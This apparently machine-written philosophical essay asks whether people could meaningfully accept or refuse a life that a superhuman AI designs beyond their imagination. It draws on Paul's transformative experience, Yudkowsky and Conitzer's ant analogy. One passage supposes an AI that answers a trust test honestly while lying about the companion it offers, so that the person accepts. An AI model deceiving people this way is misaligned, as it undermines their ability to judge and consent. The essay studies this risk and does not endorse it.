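# Whether humans can evaluate outcomes an AI designs beyond what they can imagine

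## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superhuman AI is one that outperforms people in nearly every intellectual task, including predicting how people respond. If someone builds one, it could design experiences, relationships and ways of living that no human would have come up with, and people might find some of these hard or impossible to imagine. People usually find out whether they want something by imagining it, trying it, or asking someone who has tried it, and all three may fail for such a design. The question is whether anyone could then meaningfully accept or reject it.

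Suppose an AI has modelled a woman called Mara in detail, from years of her messages, her habits and the way her voice changes when she is bored. It offers her a companion, and a life with that companion, of a kind no human has ever had. Every comparison she tries, such as a kinder husband or a wittier friend, misleads her. The AI predicts that she will treasure both the companion and the life. She tries to picture them and can't, but she still has to accept or refuse the offer.

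The value of Mara's answer depends on whether it is treated as evidence or as permission. Her yes might count as evidence that the life would suit her, just as wanting to live by the sea is some evidence that a person would like it there. But it is very weak evidence, because Mara has nothing to go on except the AI's forecast, and her yes adds nothing to that forecast. Her yes also gives permission. Patients permit operations they could not describe, and their permission is much of what separates surgery from assault. A refusal is likewise poor evidence that the life would be bad for her, yet most people would think it wrong for the AI to go ahead after she refused. People who argue about cases like this can easily misunderstand each other if one is asking whether Mara is likely to be correct and the other is asking whether the decision is hers.

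Some people in 2026 are already seriously attached, as romantic partners, to less extreme AI companions, such as characters they talk to on Replika, Character.AI or ChatGPT, according to *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*. Those companions largely imitate human partners, so a newcomer has a fair idea of what they offer, but Mara doesn't have a fair idea of what she is being offered.

### What the AI would be aiming at

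Alignment is the work of making an AI act as people want, or as is good for them. These can differ, and "good for them" can mean different things. An AI could satisfy people's preferences, give them good experiences, or do what is good for them in some wider sense. On many views of well-being, for example, a true friendship is better for someone than a false one that feels identical.

In ordinary life, what people want, what they enjoy and what is good for them usually coincide. But a writer who asks for an honest opinion of her bad novel gets what she wants when she hears the truth, and feels miserable that evening. Whether hearing it was good for her depends on what she does next.

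The gaps are wider in Mara's case. She has no preference about the companion because she has never thought of such a thing, so an AI that aims at her preferences must work out what her existing wishes imply about it. Aiming at her experiences is simpler but more worrying, because a pleasant deception might achieve that aim as well as a good companion would. An AI that aims at her good needs an account of what is good for people, which somebody has to supply or the AI has to find.

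In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses "alignment" more narrowly, to mean doing what the weaker party would want by its own concepts. If the stronger party gives up on working that out and instead maximises the weaker party's pleasure minus pain, he thinks it is acting on its own conclusions about what is good, which is not how people usually think about aligning AI. The narrower meaning has the advantage of leaving people some control over what happens. But in Mara's case it may leave the AI with nothing to work from, because her concepts may not cover the companion.

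Even "satisfying a preference" is less clear than it sounds. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the case of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky separates Fred's decision (box A) from his volition, the sense in which Fred can be said to want box B. He then offers several ways of putting what goes wrong if a helper just hands over box A:

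- Fred would have been happier on opening box B.
- Fred will predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B.
- What Fred wanted all along was "the box containing the diamond", and he only guessed that it was A.
- Had Fred known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B.

All of these give the same answer for Fred, so nobody has to choose between them, but they give different answers for Mara. Fred lacked one fact, which can be stated in a sentence, whereas it may be impossible to state what Mara lacks in a sentence. Fred also had a description in mind that fit only box B. The best Mara can offer is something like "a life I would love", which could fit almost anything, particularly if the AI can influence what she loves. An AI in this position therefore relies almost entirely on the two forecasts, that she would be happier and that she would look back and be glad.

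### Judging before and judging after

An advance judgement is a person's verdict on an outcome before it happens, and a later judgement is their verdict after living through it. When the AI predicts that Mara will treasure the companion, it is predicting her later judgement and asking her to use that prediction in place of the advance judgement she can't form.

A second distinction, between approval and endorsement, applies whenever the judgment is made. Approval is saying yes to something or rating it highly, and endorsement is approval that survives reflection and accurate information. Someone three hours into playing a slot machine approves of the next spin, but may not endorse any of the spins later, after looking at the month's bank statement.

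So Mara might treasure her companion for ten years and still withdraw her endorsement on learning how the AI chose it and which other lives the AI passed over. Predicting that she will treasure something means predicting her later approval, which doesn't settle whether she would endorse it. Endorsing it in advance is harder still, because endorsement requires accurate information, and Mara can't have that in time if the information that matters comes only from living the life. She could perhaps learn everything that anyone can put into words, think it over for a month, and endorse taking the chance. That would be an achievement, though she would not yet be endorsing the life itself.

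Neither of the two timings is plainly the one to trust. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) gives a reason to doubt advance judgement. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky expects that he would also be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". If good futures horrify intelligent visitors, then horror in advance is weak evidence against a future. Yudkowsky adds that it is not evidence in favour either, because only a very few of the discomforts that change can bring come from things getting better.

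He also describes trying the exercise on himself. He set out to invent a better world that would offend him, and filled it with ideas he disliked but could imagine someone defending, such as abolishing textbooks and treating public talk about science as rude, like giving away the end of a film. He began to wonder whether textbooks should go, and had to work hard not to be drawn in. He guessed that the trap is worse "when a world fits a single person too well". This is one writer's anecdote, and it doesn't show whether he had learned something or just been persuaded by his own invention. But Mara's AI is offering a life fitted to a single person, and it would do the fitting with far more skill than a novelist.

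Later judgement has a different weakness, because ten years with the companion might change what Mara cares about. She would then be judging the companion partly by values it had helped to shape. The philosopher Russell Blackford makes this point about radical human enhancement in *Destiny and Desire*. He thinks such enhancement is sure to change the standards by which people later judge the decision to enhance.

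### Three ways an outcome can lie beyond imagination

"Beyond imagination" covers at least three situations, and the remedy for each is different.

An unconsidered outcome is one that nobody has thought of but that a person could picture once someone described it. In everyday cases, the idea is new only to the person concerned. For example, a widower assumes that he must either stay in his house alone or move to a care home. His daughter suggests that he and three old friends buy a place together and share the cost of a nurse. He had never thought of this, but within a minute he can picture living there.

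An unexperienced outcome is one that someone can describe, but a person cannot know what it is like without living it. For example, a traveller who has never eaten durian can read many accurate accounts of the fruit and still not know its taste. Conitzer borrows a purer case from philosophy, in which a colour scientist has spent her whole life in a black-and-white environment and so does not know what it is like to see red. In his version, a superintelligent AI might understand physics and neuroscience better than anyone and still have no access to what being human is like. Such an AI could predict every word Mara will say about her companion without knowing what the words describe.

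An incomprehensible outcome is one that a person could not understand even with the best explanation. The nearest everyday case is a dog being taken to the vet for an operation. Its owner has excellent reasons but cannot make the dog understand them. Human examples are scarce because, as Conitzer points out, a human author cannot supply an option that humans could not have imagined, which is why he uses an analogy. His closest human example is quantum physics, which people still have no good intuitive grasp of a century after it was first developed. The example is awkward because physicists calculate with the theory very successfully, so they understand it in at least one sense.

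We don't know whether anything important falls into this last group. Conitzer considers the view that people could come to understand everything important, given enough time and some help from AI. He finds it more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already near a ceiling, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it. If the view is correct, nothing an AI could offer Mara would be permanently beyond her understanding, and her difficulty would be only a lack of descriptions and experience.

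The three cases need to be kept apart because they differ in what would help Mara judge the companion. If it is merely unconsidered, she needs a description, and an AI that claims it can't provide one is either deceiving her or not trying. If it is unexperienced, descriptions stop helping after a while. She would have to live some of that life, perhaps for a trial month, and accept the risk that the month changes her. If it is incomprehensible, she would learn from the trial month how the life feels but understand no better what she is agreeing to, and possibly nothing could fix that. When the cases are lumped together, a designer can claim that a plan is impossible to explain when it just hasn't been explained. A designer may also make the opposite mistake and keep improving the description when only experience would help.

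A single offer can contain all three. The idea of such a companion might be unconsidered, daily life with it might be unexperienced, and the reasons the arrangement would last forty years might be incomprehensible. Mara could then have a sound opinion about one part of the offer but not about another.

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay contains an earlier scale that overlaps with this. The scale, which he calls "distance", measures how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, they would find it "blankly incomprehensible". Medium distance matters because many things that nobody can grasp in an afternoon become clear after three years, so a failed quick explanation does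 not show that an outcome is incomprehensible. The scale leaves out experience, since a wish can be easy to explain even if nobody knows what the thing wished for feels like.

He also concludes that a warning from a person's distant, wiser self ("you're going to predictably regret that") can carry weight even when the present person can't follow the reasoning. He thinks an instruction to do some specific positive thing that the person can't comprehend should meet a much higher standard of predictability. By that rule, an AI would have more licence to stop Mara from making a mistake than to give her a life she cannot understand.

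### Where the question came from

Transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human capacities, were asking related questions at the start of the century. *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a page on Yudkowsky's website, lists some of them: whether eternal life would be boring, whether a linear increase in fun requires an exponential increase in intelligence, and whether people would have to remove their own capacity for boredom. In *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) argued that some "posthuman" modes of being, or ways of living that extreme enhancement could make possible, would be very worthwhile, and that it could be very good for human beings to become posthuman. This raises the question of how present-day humans would recognise the worthwhile ones.

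Early alignment writers approached the same subject by asking what kind of world a friendly superintelligence should create. The 2004 essay proposed that the AI act on idealised preferences, which are roughly what people would want if they were fully informed, able to imagine each option and thinking clearly. Yudkowsky's *Fun Theory*, a series of essays on the same subject, is described as "a concrete theory of transhuman values".

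One essay in that series is the closest precedent for Mara's case. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues against nonsentient romantic partners built to a person's tastes, which he calls "catgirls". A friend had told Yudkowsky he wanted to spend a million years with them. When Yudkowsky objected that the friend would get bored, the friend proposed modifying his own brain to prevent it. Two years later the friend had changed his mind, without ever having had such a partner. Yudkowsky's main objection is that love between two sentient people is about the most complicated enjoyable thing humans do, and that replacing one of them with a custom-made object would make human life simpler and poorer.

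A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought he was imagining partners that were too easy. The commenter argued that anyone designing a companion for the human partner's real flourishing would search the whole space of possible minds, of which human minds occupy a tiny part. The best companions might lie well outside that part and be enormously better than any human, so insisting on human partners could deprive people of a staggering amount of quality of life. The commenter did allow that keeping humanity together might justify that loss. Yudkowsky replied that someone who loves a thing without feelings is either deceiving themselves or has changed what they value, and in any case is missing out on sympathy with another mind. This reply applies only to companions that feel nothing, so it doesn't answer the commenter's claim about the space of minds. Yudkowsky had already set sentient companions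 aside as raising a different class of objections. Neither of them asked how the human would recognise the better companion. The question didn't arise for the commenter, who assumed a designer who already knew exactly what flourishing meant for that person.

Philosophers have studied choices that change the person who makes them. L. A. Paul calls the central case a transformative experience, which teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. She writes about human life as it is now and does not consider superhuman AI.

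Alignment researchers have mostly worked on other questions. Conitzer suspects that many of them, including some who worry about losing control of AI, are implicitly imagining a system less far beyond people than people are beyond ants. He also thinks some choose problems because they are concrete enough to run experiments on today.

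## Judging an experience one has never had

If life with the companion is an unexperienced outcome, no description can tell Mara what it would be like. L. A. Paul thinks that this ignorance prevents people from making big decisions the way they normally do. Her main example is having a first child, and most of what she says about it applies to Mara. The main difference is that an AI like Mara's could make real a few possibilities that Paul sets aside as science fiction.

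### Paul's argument

People deciding whether to have a child usually try to picture life as a parent, try to picture life without children, and choose whichever looks better. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that nobody can choose rationally this way. Her argument has four premises:

1. To choose rationally, a person must give each possible outcome a value and a probability, at least roughly. She multiplies the two, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total, which is its expected value.
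2. In some decisions, the value of an outcome to her depends mostly on what living it would be like.
3. With some experiences, she can't know what they are like until she has had them.
4. If she can't know what an outcome would be like, she can't give it even a rough value.

If all four are true, nobody can rationally choose or refuse such an experience by thinking about what it would be like. Someone who stays childless because she is sure she would hate being a parent makes the same mistake as someone who has a child because she is sure she would love it. Paul doesn't claim that every decision to have a child is irrational, since a person who needs an heir or more help on the farm has a reason that doesn't depend on what parenthood feels like.

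The idea that we can't know what some experiences are like before having them rests on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, the source of Conitzer's colour scientist. Jackson's scientist, Mary, knows every scientific fact about light, eyes and brains before she leaves her black-and-white room. She still learns something when she sees red, so Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. Paul needs only the observation that Mary lacked something until she had the experience, not Jackson's conclusion. Paul adds that Mary also doesn't know beforehand whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Even if someone told her to expect delight, she wouldn't know what delight at seeing red is like.

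Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, repeats two descriptions of durian from Paul's 2014 book on the subject, that it smells like dead rats and that people either love it or despise it. Someone who has never tasted durian can read both and still not know whether she will like it.

Decision theorists have rules for people who can't estimate probabilities, but Paul argues that these don't help. A cautious chooser can pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad (maximin), and a bold one can pick the option whose best outcome is best (maximax). Both rules work for a restaurant diner who has eaten good and bad fish before, but not for one tasting Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, for the first time, because that diner has no values to use in either rule. Paul says that labelling the outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting" isn't enough, because the diner needs to know how delicious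 and how disgusting they would be.

This seems too strong for Vegemite, since most adults have eaten enough nasty things to know roughly how bad a mouthful of food can get. It is more convincing for Mara, because ten years with the companion could be better or worse than anything she can compare it with.

Some critics reject the first premise. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, describes a view common among economists that a choice is rational if the person's preferences are consistent, and that nobody has to calculate those preferences from values in their head. That may be right as an account of decision theory, but it doesn't help Mara much, because she has no preference yet and wants to know how to form one.

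The second premise is also open to doubt, because people often care about more than how a life feels. In *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, the philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy imagines one of the last two members of a dying culture, who has a child to keep the culture going. Paul answers that, in cases like this, parenthood might turn out to feel so good or so bad that the feeling outweighs everything else. Krishnamurthy replies that a person can know, by examining what she cares about, that this obligation matters more to her. If Mara had promised to spend the next ten years looking after her brother, she might refuse the companion because of that promise, without needing to imagine what having it would be like.

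### Whether imagination can get there anyway

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, reports that she knew a lot about parenthood before she had a child. She had partly parental feelings towards a sister seven years younger, and she had watched a close friend raise a baby, whom she came to love. When her own child arrived she felt a joy she had never felt before, but she had known that she would. Harman also points out that Paul's claim is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that nobody knows in advance whether their baby will sleep. Paul's argument requires that a person can't know what it would be like to live with either a baby who sleeps or one who doesn't, and Harman thinks this is false.

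Krishnamurthy makes a related point by moving Mary to a pink room. Having seen pink, Mary can tell something about how she will react to red. Krishnamurthy argues that most people deciding whether to have children are in a similar position, because parenthood consists largely of things they have already done with someone else, such as caring, playing, laughing and getting angry. Paul could reply that red is still very different from pink, but the same reasoning would imply that nobody can rationally choose an ice cream, since eating chocolate ice cream on a new day in a new mood is also a unique experience.

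Other critics blame weak imaginations. In *What Imagination Teaches*, Kind (2020) argues that skilled imaginers can sometimes build up, step by step, to experiences radically different from any they have had. A babysitter might get partway to imagining parenthood like this. Nomy Arpaly, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, thinks that people mostly just fail to consider the details. For example, few people have noticed that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, though anyone could have worked it out. She adds that people overrate their imaginations and so ignore good evidence, as when a family doesn't believe a depressed relative's account of depression.

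Paul has replied to Harman that if she could project what parenthood was like from her earlier experiences, then having a child wasn't transformative for her, because the transformation had already happened. This reply is consistent, but it makes Paul's claim much less informative, since it becomes true by definition that nobody can imagine a transformative experience in advance. The interesting question is then how many experiences are transformative, and for whom. So Mara can't rely on Paul's list of transformative experiences, and has to ask whether her own past is enough for her to imagine what the companion would be like.

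The answer probably depends on what the AI is offering. Suppose it offered her a new sense instead, such as feeling the direction of magnetic north. She knows what it is like to have senses, and she can see that this one would be useful on a walk. But she has had no experience as close to sensing magnetic north as seeing pink is to seeing red. According to the encyclopedia, which is sympathetic to several of the critics, both the appeal to similar experiences and the appeal to better imagination are weakest for a new sense. Kind's techniques might shrink the gap, but it is hard to see how anyone without the sense could check that they had worked.

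A new kind of bond is less clear. Mara has missed people, been bored by them and felt understood by them, and life with the companion would presumably involve some of this. But she doesn't know which of her past relationships is close enough to the new bond to guide her, as pink is close to red. A Mary who has seen only pink may predict red well and green badly, and she can't tell from inside the room which colour is behind the door. Mara is in a worse position, because the comparisons that occur to her (a kinder husband, a wittier friend) are misleading, and she might feel confident about them. The AI could help by telling her which comparisons to keep and which to drop, but she would then be relying on the AI's word as well as her imagination.

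Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This suggests that the line between familiar and transformative experiences matters less than Paul supposes. But people could still be bad at predicting both, and such a study only covers outcomes that human beings already live through.

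### Knowing the value without knowing the feel

Harman's second objection, to the fourth premise, is more useful to Mara because it works even if she can't imagine the companion at all. Harman describes a box that many people have opened. They all say it gave them an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated, they are glad they opened it, and they seem to be living more fulfilling lives. She then describes a second box whose openers all report something horrible and seem less happy ever since. A newcomer who has no idea what is in either box can still know that the first is worth opening and the second isn't.

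Harman seems clearly right about this, so the fourth premise is false as it stands. Witnesses can be wrong. Harman notes that people may hide the hard parts, and that a parent can reasonably be glad to have a child they love even if their life would have gone better without one. She thinks these are reasons to ask witnesses why they judge as they do, but that relying on them is still generally reasonable.

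Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, reaches a similar result without asking anyone what the experience was like. He grants Paul that people can't know in advance what parenthood will feel like, and that this feeling determines whether having a child is good for them overall. But how an experience feels depends on outward events and on what the person is like, and other people can study both. Sharadin uses the term "linking principles" for the statistical facts that connect these events and traits to good or bad feelings. For example, supertasters have more taste buds than most people, and more sensitive ones, and tend to dislike strong flavours. Someone who knows that she is a supertaster and that Vegemite is very salty can predict that she won't enjoy it, even though she can't imagine the taste.

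Sharadin claims only to predict whether an experience will be good or bad, not how good or bad. That is enough if the prediction is nearly certain. If Mara is 60% confident that the life would be good, she also needs to know how good and how bad it might be, because a smaller chance of something terrible can outweigh a larger chance of something pleasant.

He also finds a use for unreliable imagining. If Mara tries to picture the companion and feels dread, she can learn something about her own attitude from that dread, even if the picture is wrong in every detail. Her attitude is part of what she is like, so it affects how the life would go for her.

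Paul has two replies to this. The first concerns statistics. Suppose surveys showed that people are generally happier without children (she thinks the evidence leans that way, but calls it mixed and controversial). Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, would then have to stay childless because of the averages. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally's own feelings should count for nothing. This objection has some force against crude averages, but much less against an AI that has modelled Mara in particular, because its forecast would take her feelings into account, among other things.

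Paul concedes the point in passing. If a perfect physical duplicate of a woman had a child and then told her how to value the outcomes, the woman could do the calculation. Paul calls this a "pretend scenario", irrelevant to real prospective parents. Elsewhere she says that the duplicate probably couldn't tell the woman what parenthood is like, so Paul seems to accept that a person can learn the value of an experience without learning what it feels like. The duplicate scenario is very relevant to Mara, because a detailed enough model of her might tell her some of what a duplicate could.

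Paul's other reply is that, to make such choices authentically, people should imagine the possible lives and assign the values themselves. According to Villiger, this implies that someone who miraculously knew the right value without imagining the outcome would still not be choosing authentically. The objection therefore no longer depends on ignorance, since Mara could have excellent evidence that she would love the life and still feel that somebody else had done the choosing. Whether that should bother her depends on why she is being asked. If the aim is to find out whether the life would suit her, it matters very little who worked out the answer.

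### Calculating with an unknown value

Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, says that the decision has a "hole" where the value of the experience would normally go. Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, sets out to show that decision theory can be reformulated to handle such cases. He treats a person's future utility, meaning how much they will value the outcome, as an unknown fact about the world, like the weather. A person who doesn't know whether it will rain can still decide whether to take an umbrella. In the same way, Mara can list the values that the life might have for her, give each a probability, and take the weighted average.

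Suppose that refusing is worth 0. From the reports of people who have accepted similar offers, Mara gives a probability of 0.6 to the life being worth +100 to her and 0.4 to its being worth −80. Accepting is then worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−80) = 60 − 32 = 28,

so she should accept, if she is content to go by averages. If she is very cautious and uses maximin, she should refuse, because −80 is worse than 0.

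Now suppose that the people whose reports she used differ from her in some way that matters. Perhaps they were mostly lonely and she isn't, and for people like her the chance of a good result is only 0.4. Accepting is then worth

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−80) = 40 − 48 = −8,

and she should refuse. The two options are equal when the chance of a good result is about 0.44, so a fairly small error about whom she resembles can reverse the decision. An error about how bad the bad result is can matter as much. With the original probabilities, accepting is worth nothing if the bad result is −150 rather than −80. Her figures also assume that one person's +100 means the same as another's, which nobody knows how to check very well.

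The philosopher Sarah Moss has examined when a person can know a probability from other people's reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her view with childbirth. If half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, a pregnant woman might conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding it so. But suppose the figure is 10% among those who decline an epidural. If she is going to decline one, or can't rule it out, she doesn't know that her chance is 50%. The same goes for Mara and the lonely people. It may be hard to tell which traits matter for a transformative experience, so she might not know her own chance even with plenty of data.

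Moss's point is about knowledge, but Mara can choose with less than that. If she thinks the probability that she belongs with the people who do worse is *q*, accepting is worth 28 − 36*q* on average across the two groups. This is positive until *q* reaches about 0.78, so on these numbers she could think she probably differs from the witnesses and still do better, on average, by accepting. But she can't do the calculation without some idea of which groups there are and how they fared.

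### When nobody has had the experience

All of those numbers came from people who had already lived the life. If Mara is the first to live it, there are no such numbers, and the only testimony is the designer's forecast. Nobody has opened Harman's boxes, nobody can respond to the survey, and Moss's question of which group Mara belongs to can't be answered because there are no groups yet.

The AI hasn't lived the life any more than Mara has, so its forecast isn't quite ordinary testimony either. The AI is more like Mary in her room. Paul grants in a footnote that Jackson's original Mary, who has a complete science of the brain, might know which brain states seeing red will cause in her, and so, arguably, which beliefs and desires. Paul leaves this possibility out because ordinary people have no access to such knowledge. A superhuman AI might have some, and could use it to forecast how Mara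 will react.

It is unclear how Mara's AI would know this. Harman imagines a trusted adviser who says that the vast majority of people with a certain personality have richer lives as parents. This adviser is reporting what happened to other people, whereas Mara's AI would have to apply linking principles it learned from other experiences to one outside that set. Sharadin's supertaster case also requires some extrapolation, but not much, because many supertasters have tried strong foods. Nobody, except perhaps the AI, can say how much extrapolation Mara's case requires.

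Mara can still look for indirect evidence. She might ask the AI to predict, in sealed notes, how she will react to fifty things that are new to her, such as foods, pieces of music and strangers at dinner. If it gets 48 right, she has learned that it predicts her reactions to existing things well. That should raise her confidence in the bigger forecast, though it is weaker evidence about something very different from them. An AI that wanted her to accept could also make honest predictions in the test and still lie about the companion.

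Waiting for others to go first would give Mara only limited help in judging the companion an AI has designed for her. Suppose a thousand people accept companions and most are delighted. If the AI designed each companion for one person, none of them has tried Mara's. Their reports are evidence of how well the AI designs companions, which gives her some reason to accept hers, just as a restaurant's reputation is a reason to order an unfamiliar dish. But the more closely the AI fits a life to Mara, the less she can learn about that life from other people's experience.

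### Choosing in order to find out

In her 2014 book, Paul proposes a solution that doesn't rely on testimony from people who have had the experience. She argues that people can rationally choose a transformative experience for the sake of discovery. A person can't know whether she will like the new life, but she can know whether she wants to find out what it is like and how it will change her. *Choosing to be changed* quotes the book as saying "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become". Refusing can also be rational if the person prefers not to find out.

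Villiger reports that this proposal was not well received, and he gives three objections. First, if the unknown feel of an experience can outweigh every other consideration, Paul must explain why it can't also outweigh the value of discovery. Second, the kind of value discovery has is unclear. If it lies in how discovering feels, a person can't know it in advance, and if it doesn't, Paul should treat it like the other values she thinks are not enough to base the decision on. Third, the proposal doesn't help anyone choose between two transformative options.

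The first objection may be a little unfair, since a person could want to know what something is like even if it turned out to be awful. Krishnamurthy gives the example of someone who tries Indian food for the first time, doesn't like it, and is glad to have tried it. But a bad meal lasts only an hour, much less than a life designed by an AI. The objection about two options is the serious one for Mara, because an AI that can design one unheard-of life can presumably design ten thousand. All of them would offer discovery, but some would be dreadful. If discovery were her only reason for choosing, she would have no grounds for preferring the AI's best design to its worst.

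*Choosing to be changed* suggests adding a different kind of reason. In its example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't know what it would be like or how it would change her. But she knows that she is a doctor and that helping people in need matters to her, which gives her a reason to go that she can defend however the experience turns out. Mara may have reasons like this. If she believes that love should be between two people who could each have chosen someone else, and the AI has built the companion to love her, she can refuse without having to imagine the experience. Such reasons depend on her existing commitments, though, and she may find that none of them applies to a bond of this kind, or that two of them conflict.

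### Outcomes missing from the list

The calculations so far assume that Mara can at least list what might happen, but she might not be able to. If she has never thought of an outcome, she leaves it out of her calculation entirely rather than giving it a low probability. Economists and philosophers call this unawareness, and they call the discovery of new possibilities awareness growth. Villiger notes that Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2022) treat Paul's problem as an instance of unawareness. On their view, someone facing a transformative experience knows neither which outcome will happen nor what the possible outcomes are.

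The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed a rule that when a person becomes aware of a new possibility, she should lower the probabilities of the old ones but keep them in the same proportions to each other. Say Mara gives the good outcome a probability of 0.6 and the bad one 0.4. Then she realises that the companion might leave her own feelings much as they are but cause her friends to drift away, and she gives this a probability of 0.2. Under the rule, the other two fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which is still a ratio of three to two.

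Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality doesn't always require this, because learning of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. That seems right in Mara's case. If she had to think of the drifting friends herself, she might reasonably wonder what else the AI had left out, and trust its good forecast less.

Deciding is harder beforehand, when Mara suspects that her list is incomplete but can't say what is missing. She can add a line for "something I haven't thought of". If she gives it a probability of 0.2 and an average value of *v*, accepting is worth 22.4 + 0.2*v*. She should accept if this is positive, which requires *v* to be above −112, but she can't tell from the theory whether it is. She also has little basis for the probability of 0.2, because she can't count possibilities she hasn't thought of. She could look at how often similar decisions have surprised people,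 and whether the surprises were mostly pleasant, but it is unclear which decisions are similar to choosing a completely new kind of life.

This way of thinking can show her what to ask for. She can ask the AI to extend the list, since it has probably thought of things she hasn't. She can also ask for a way out. Suppose she could leave after a month, losing no more than 20 whatever had happened. Then she would lose at most 20 from either the bad outcome on her list or anything missing from it, and accepting would be worth at least 0.48 × 100 − 0.32 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 37.6, which is better than the 28 she started with. This depends on her still being able to leave after a month, and still wanting to if the life turned out to be bad for her.

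## Judging a design too complex to inspect

Mara can ask the AI to complete her list of what might happen, but this helps only if she understands what it adds. A detailed forty-year plan for a life might have millions of interacting parts. She can't check them all, so she has to judge the design from an explanation. The AI might be unable to explain it to her, or it might give an explanation that she follows and likes even though the design is bad.

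### Ants with human helpers

Conitzer uses his ant analogy to show what happens when explanation fails. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs by these humans. Each memoir represents a method of aligning a superintelligent AI with people, and he assumes that each method works as intended.

1. The humans do the tasks that the ants care about and nothing else. They build bridges and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, nobody has ever studied disease, and the colonies collapse.
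2. The humans can act as they like, and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on huge farms and release them beside the colonies in order to spear them, and some ants get eaten. The ants would think this worse than having no humans around, but they can't grasp what an anteater farm is.
3. The humans can study whatever they want in their spare time, but they do only the same jobs for the ants as before. An AI trained to copy demonstrations might behave like this. They identify the fungus that is killing the colonies and do nothing about it.
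4. The humans can only pass on information, like an AI that just answers questions. They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are. They can't explain infection, so the ants have no defence against the fungus.
5. The humans can act on what they know, but only in ways that ants recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony. They can't develop an antifungal drug, because that is too far from anything an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.
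6. The humans can do anything except alter what the ants hold sacred, such as the ant hill. They settle other planets and guard the Earth against meteorites and new diseases. The ants are safe, but they can never leave, even if they would have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills.
7. A council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy it decides that they would like some ants to travel at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question means anything, because an ant that could understand the options would be a different creature.

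Conitzer concludes that none of these is completely satisfactory, though he allows that people might settle for some of them.

A reader can easily tell that the antifungal drug is good for the ants and the anteater farm is bad for them, but only because the reader knows what a fungus is. Both are equally baffling to an ant. If the ants forbid everything they can't understand, they lose the drug, but allowing it may get them the farm. To get only the drug, they need someone else to tell the two apart. Mara is in the same position if her companion is incomprehensible to her, and restricting the AI to actions she recognises would probably leave her with a companion much like a human one.

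Conitzer assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are, and that people use AI only by communicating with it, much as they do now. He calls this the "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption. Without it, the humans might make the ants clever enough to understand infection. An AI might do the same for Mara, but she would first have to decide, with her current mind, whether to let the AI alter it.

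### Whether people are really like ants

The analogy requires a very large gap in understanding, and there may never be one. Conitzer considers an AI that understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could follow such an AI's reasons with enough effort, and could usefully take part in decisions. He isn't confident that the gap will stay this small. In particular, he doubts that human intelligence is near a ceiling, because humans appeared so recently.

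Even if he is too pessimistic, neither Mara nor any other single person could check her companion's design if it draws on thirty subjects that each take a lifetime to learn. Thirty experts could each check one part, which is roughly how people approve an airliner that no single engineer fully understands. They would also need to find the faults that arise only when the parts interact, and Mara would have to trust them all. She would still be in a much better position than the ants, because people would be doing the checking.

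David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks there is no concept that people are inherently unable to understand. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he responds to the idea that AI might be to people as people are to ants. He argues that brains are general-purpose computers that can run any program, within limits of speed and memory. Technology can raise those limits, because whatever makes an AI think faster could also make people think faster. Some people object that a mind might need special hardware for certain concepts, as a human brain might for love. Deutsch answers that a person who lacked the hardware could be given an artificial device that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain.

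Deutsch and Conitzer could both be right, because Deutsch relies on extra hardware, which Conitzer's assumption rules out. Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand in principle, but Mara has to answer within her lifetime using the brain she has. Deutsch gives the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of learning it, but never will because he won't ever want it enough to go through the learning. Mara could be in the same position with a design that would take sixty years to learn.

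Running a program is also different from understanding what it does. A clerk with enough paper could carry out any calculation by following written instructions, without knowing what the calculation was for. If general-purpose computing guarantees only that ability, Mara might still be unable to grasp the reasons for the design. Deutsch says explanations are separate from hardware, but his argument that people can reach every explanation still depends heavily on hardware that people could add.

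Researchers who try to explain the inner workings of AI models have a similar dispute. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines alien concepts as ones that affect what a model computes but that humans are fundamentally unable to understand. It conjectures that there are none, a position it calls explanatory optimism. The conjecture implies that explanations of machine concepts exist, but not that Mara has the memory, speed and attention to follow them, which the paper lists as areas where humans are limited.

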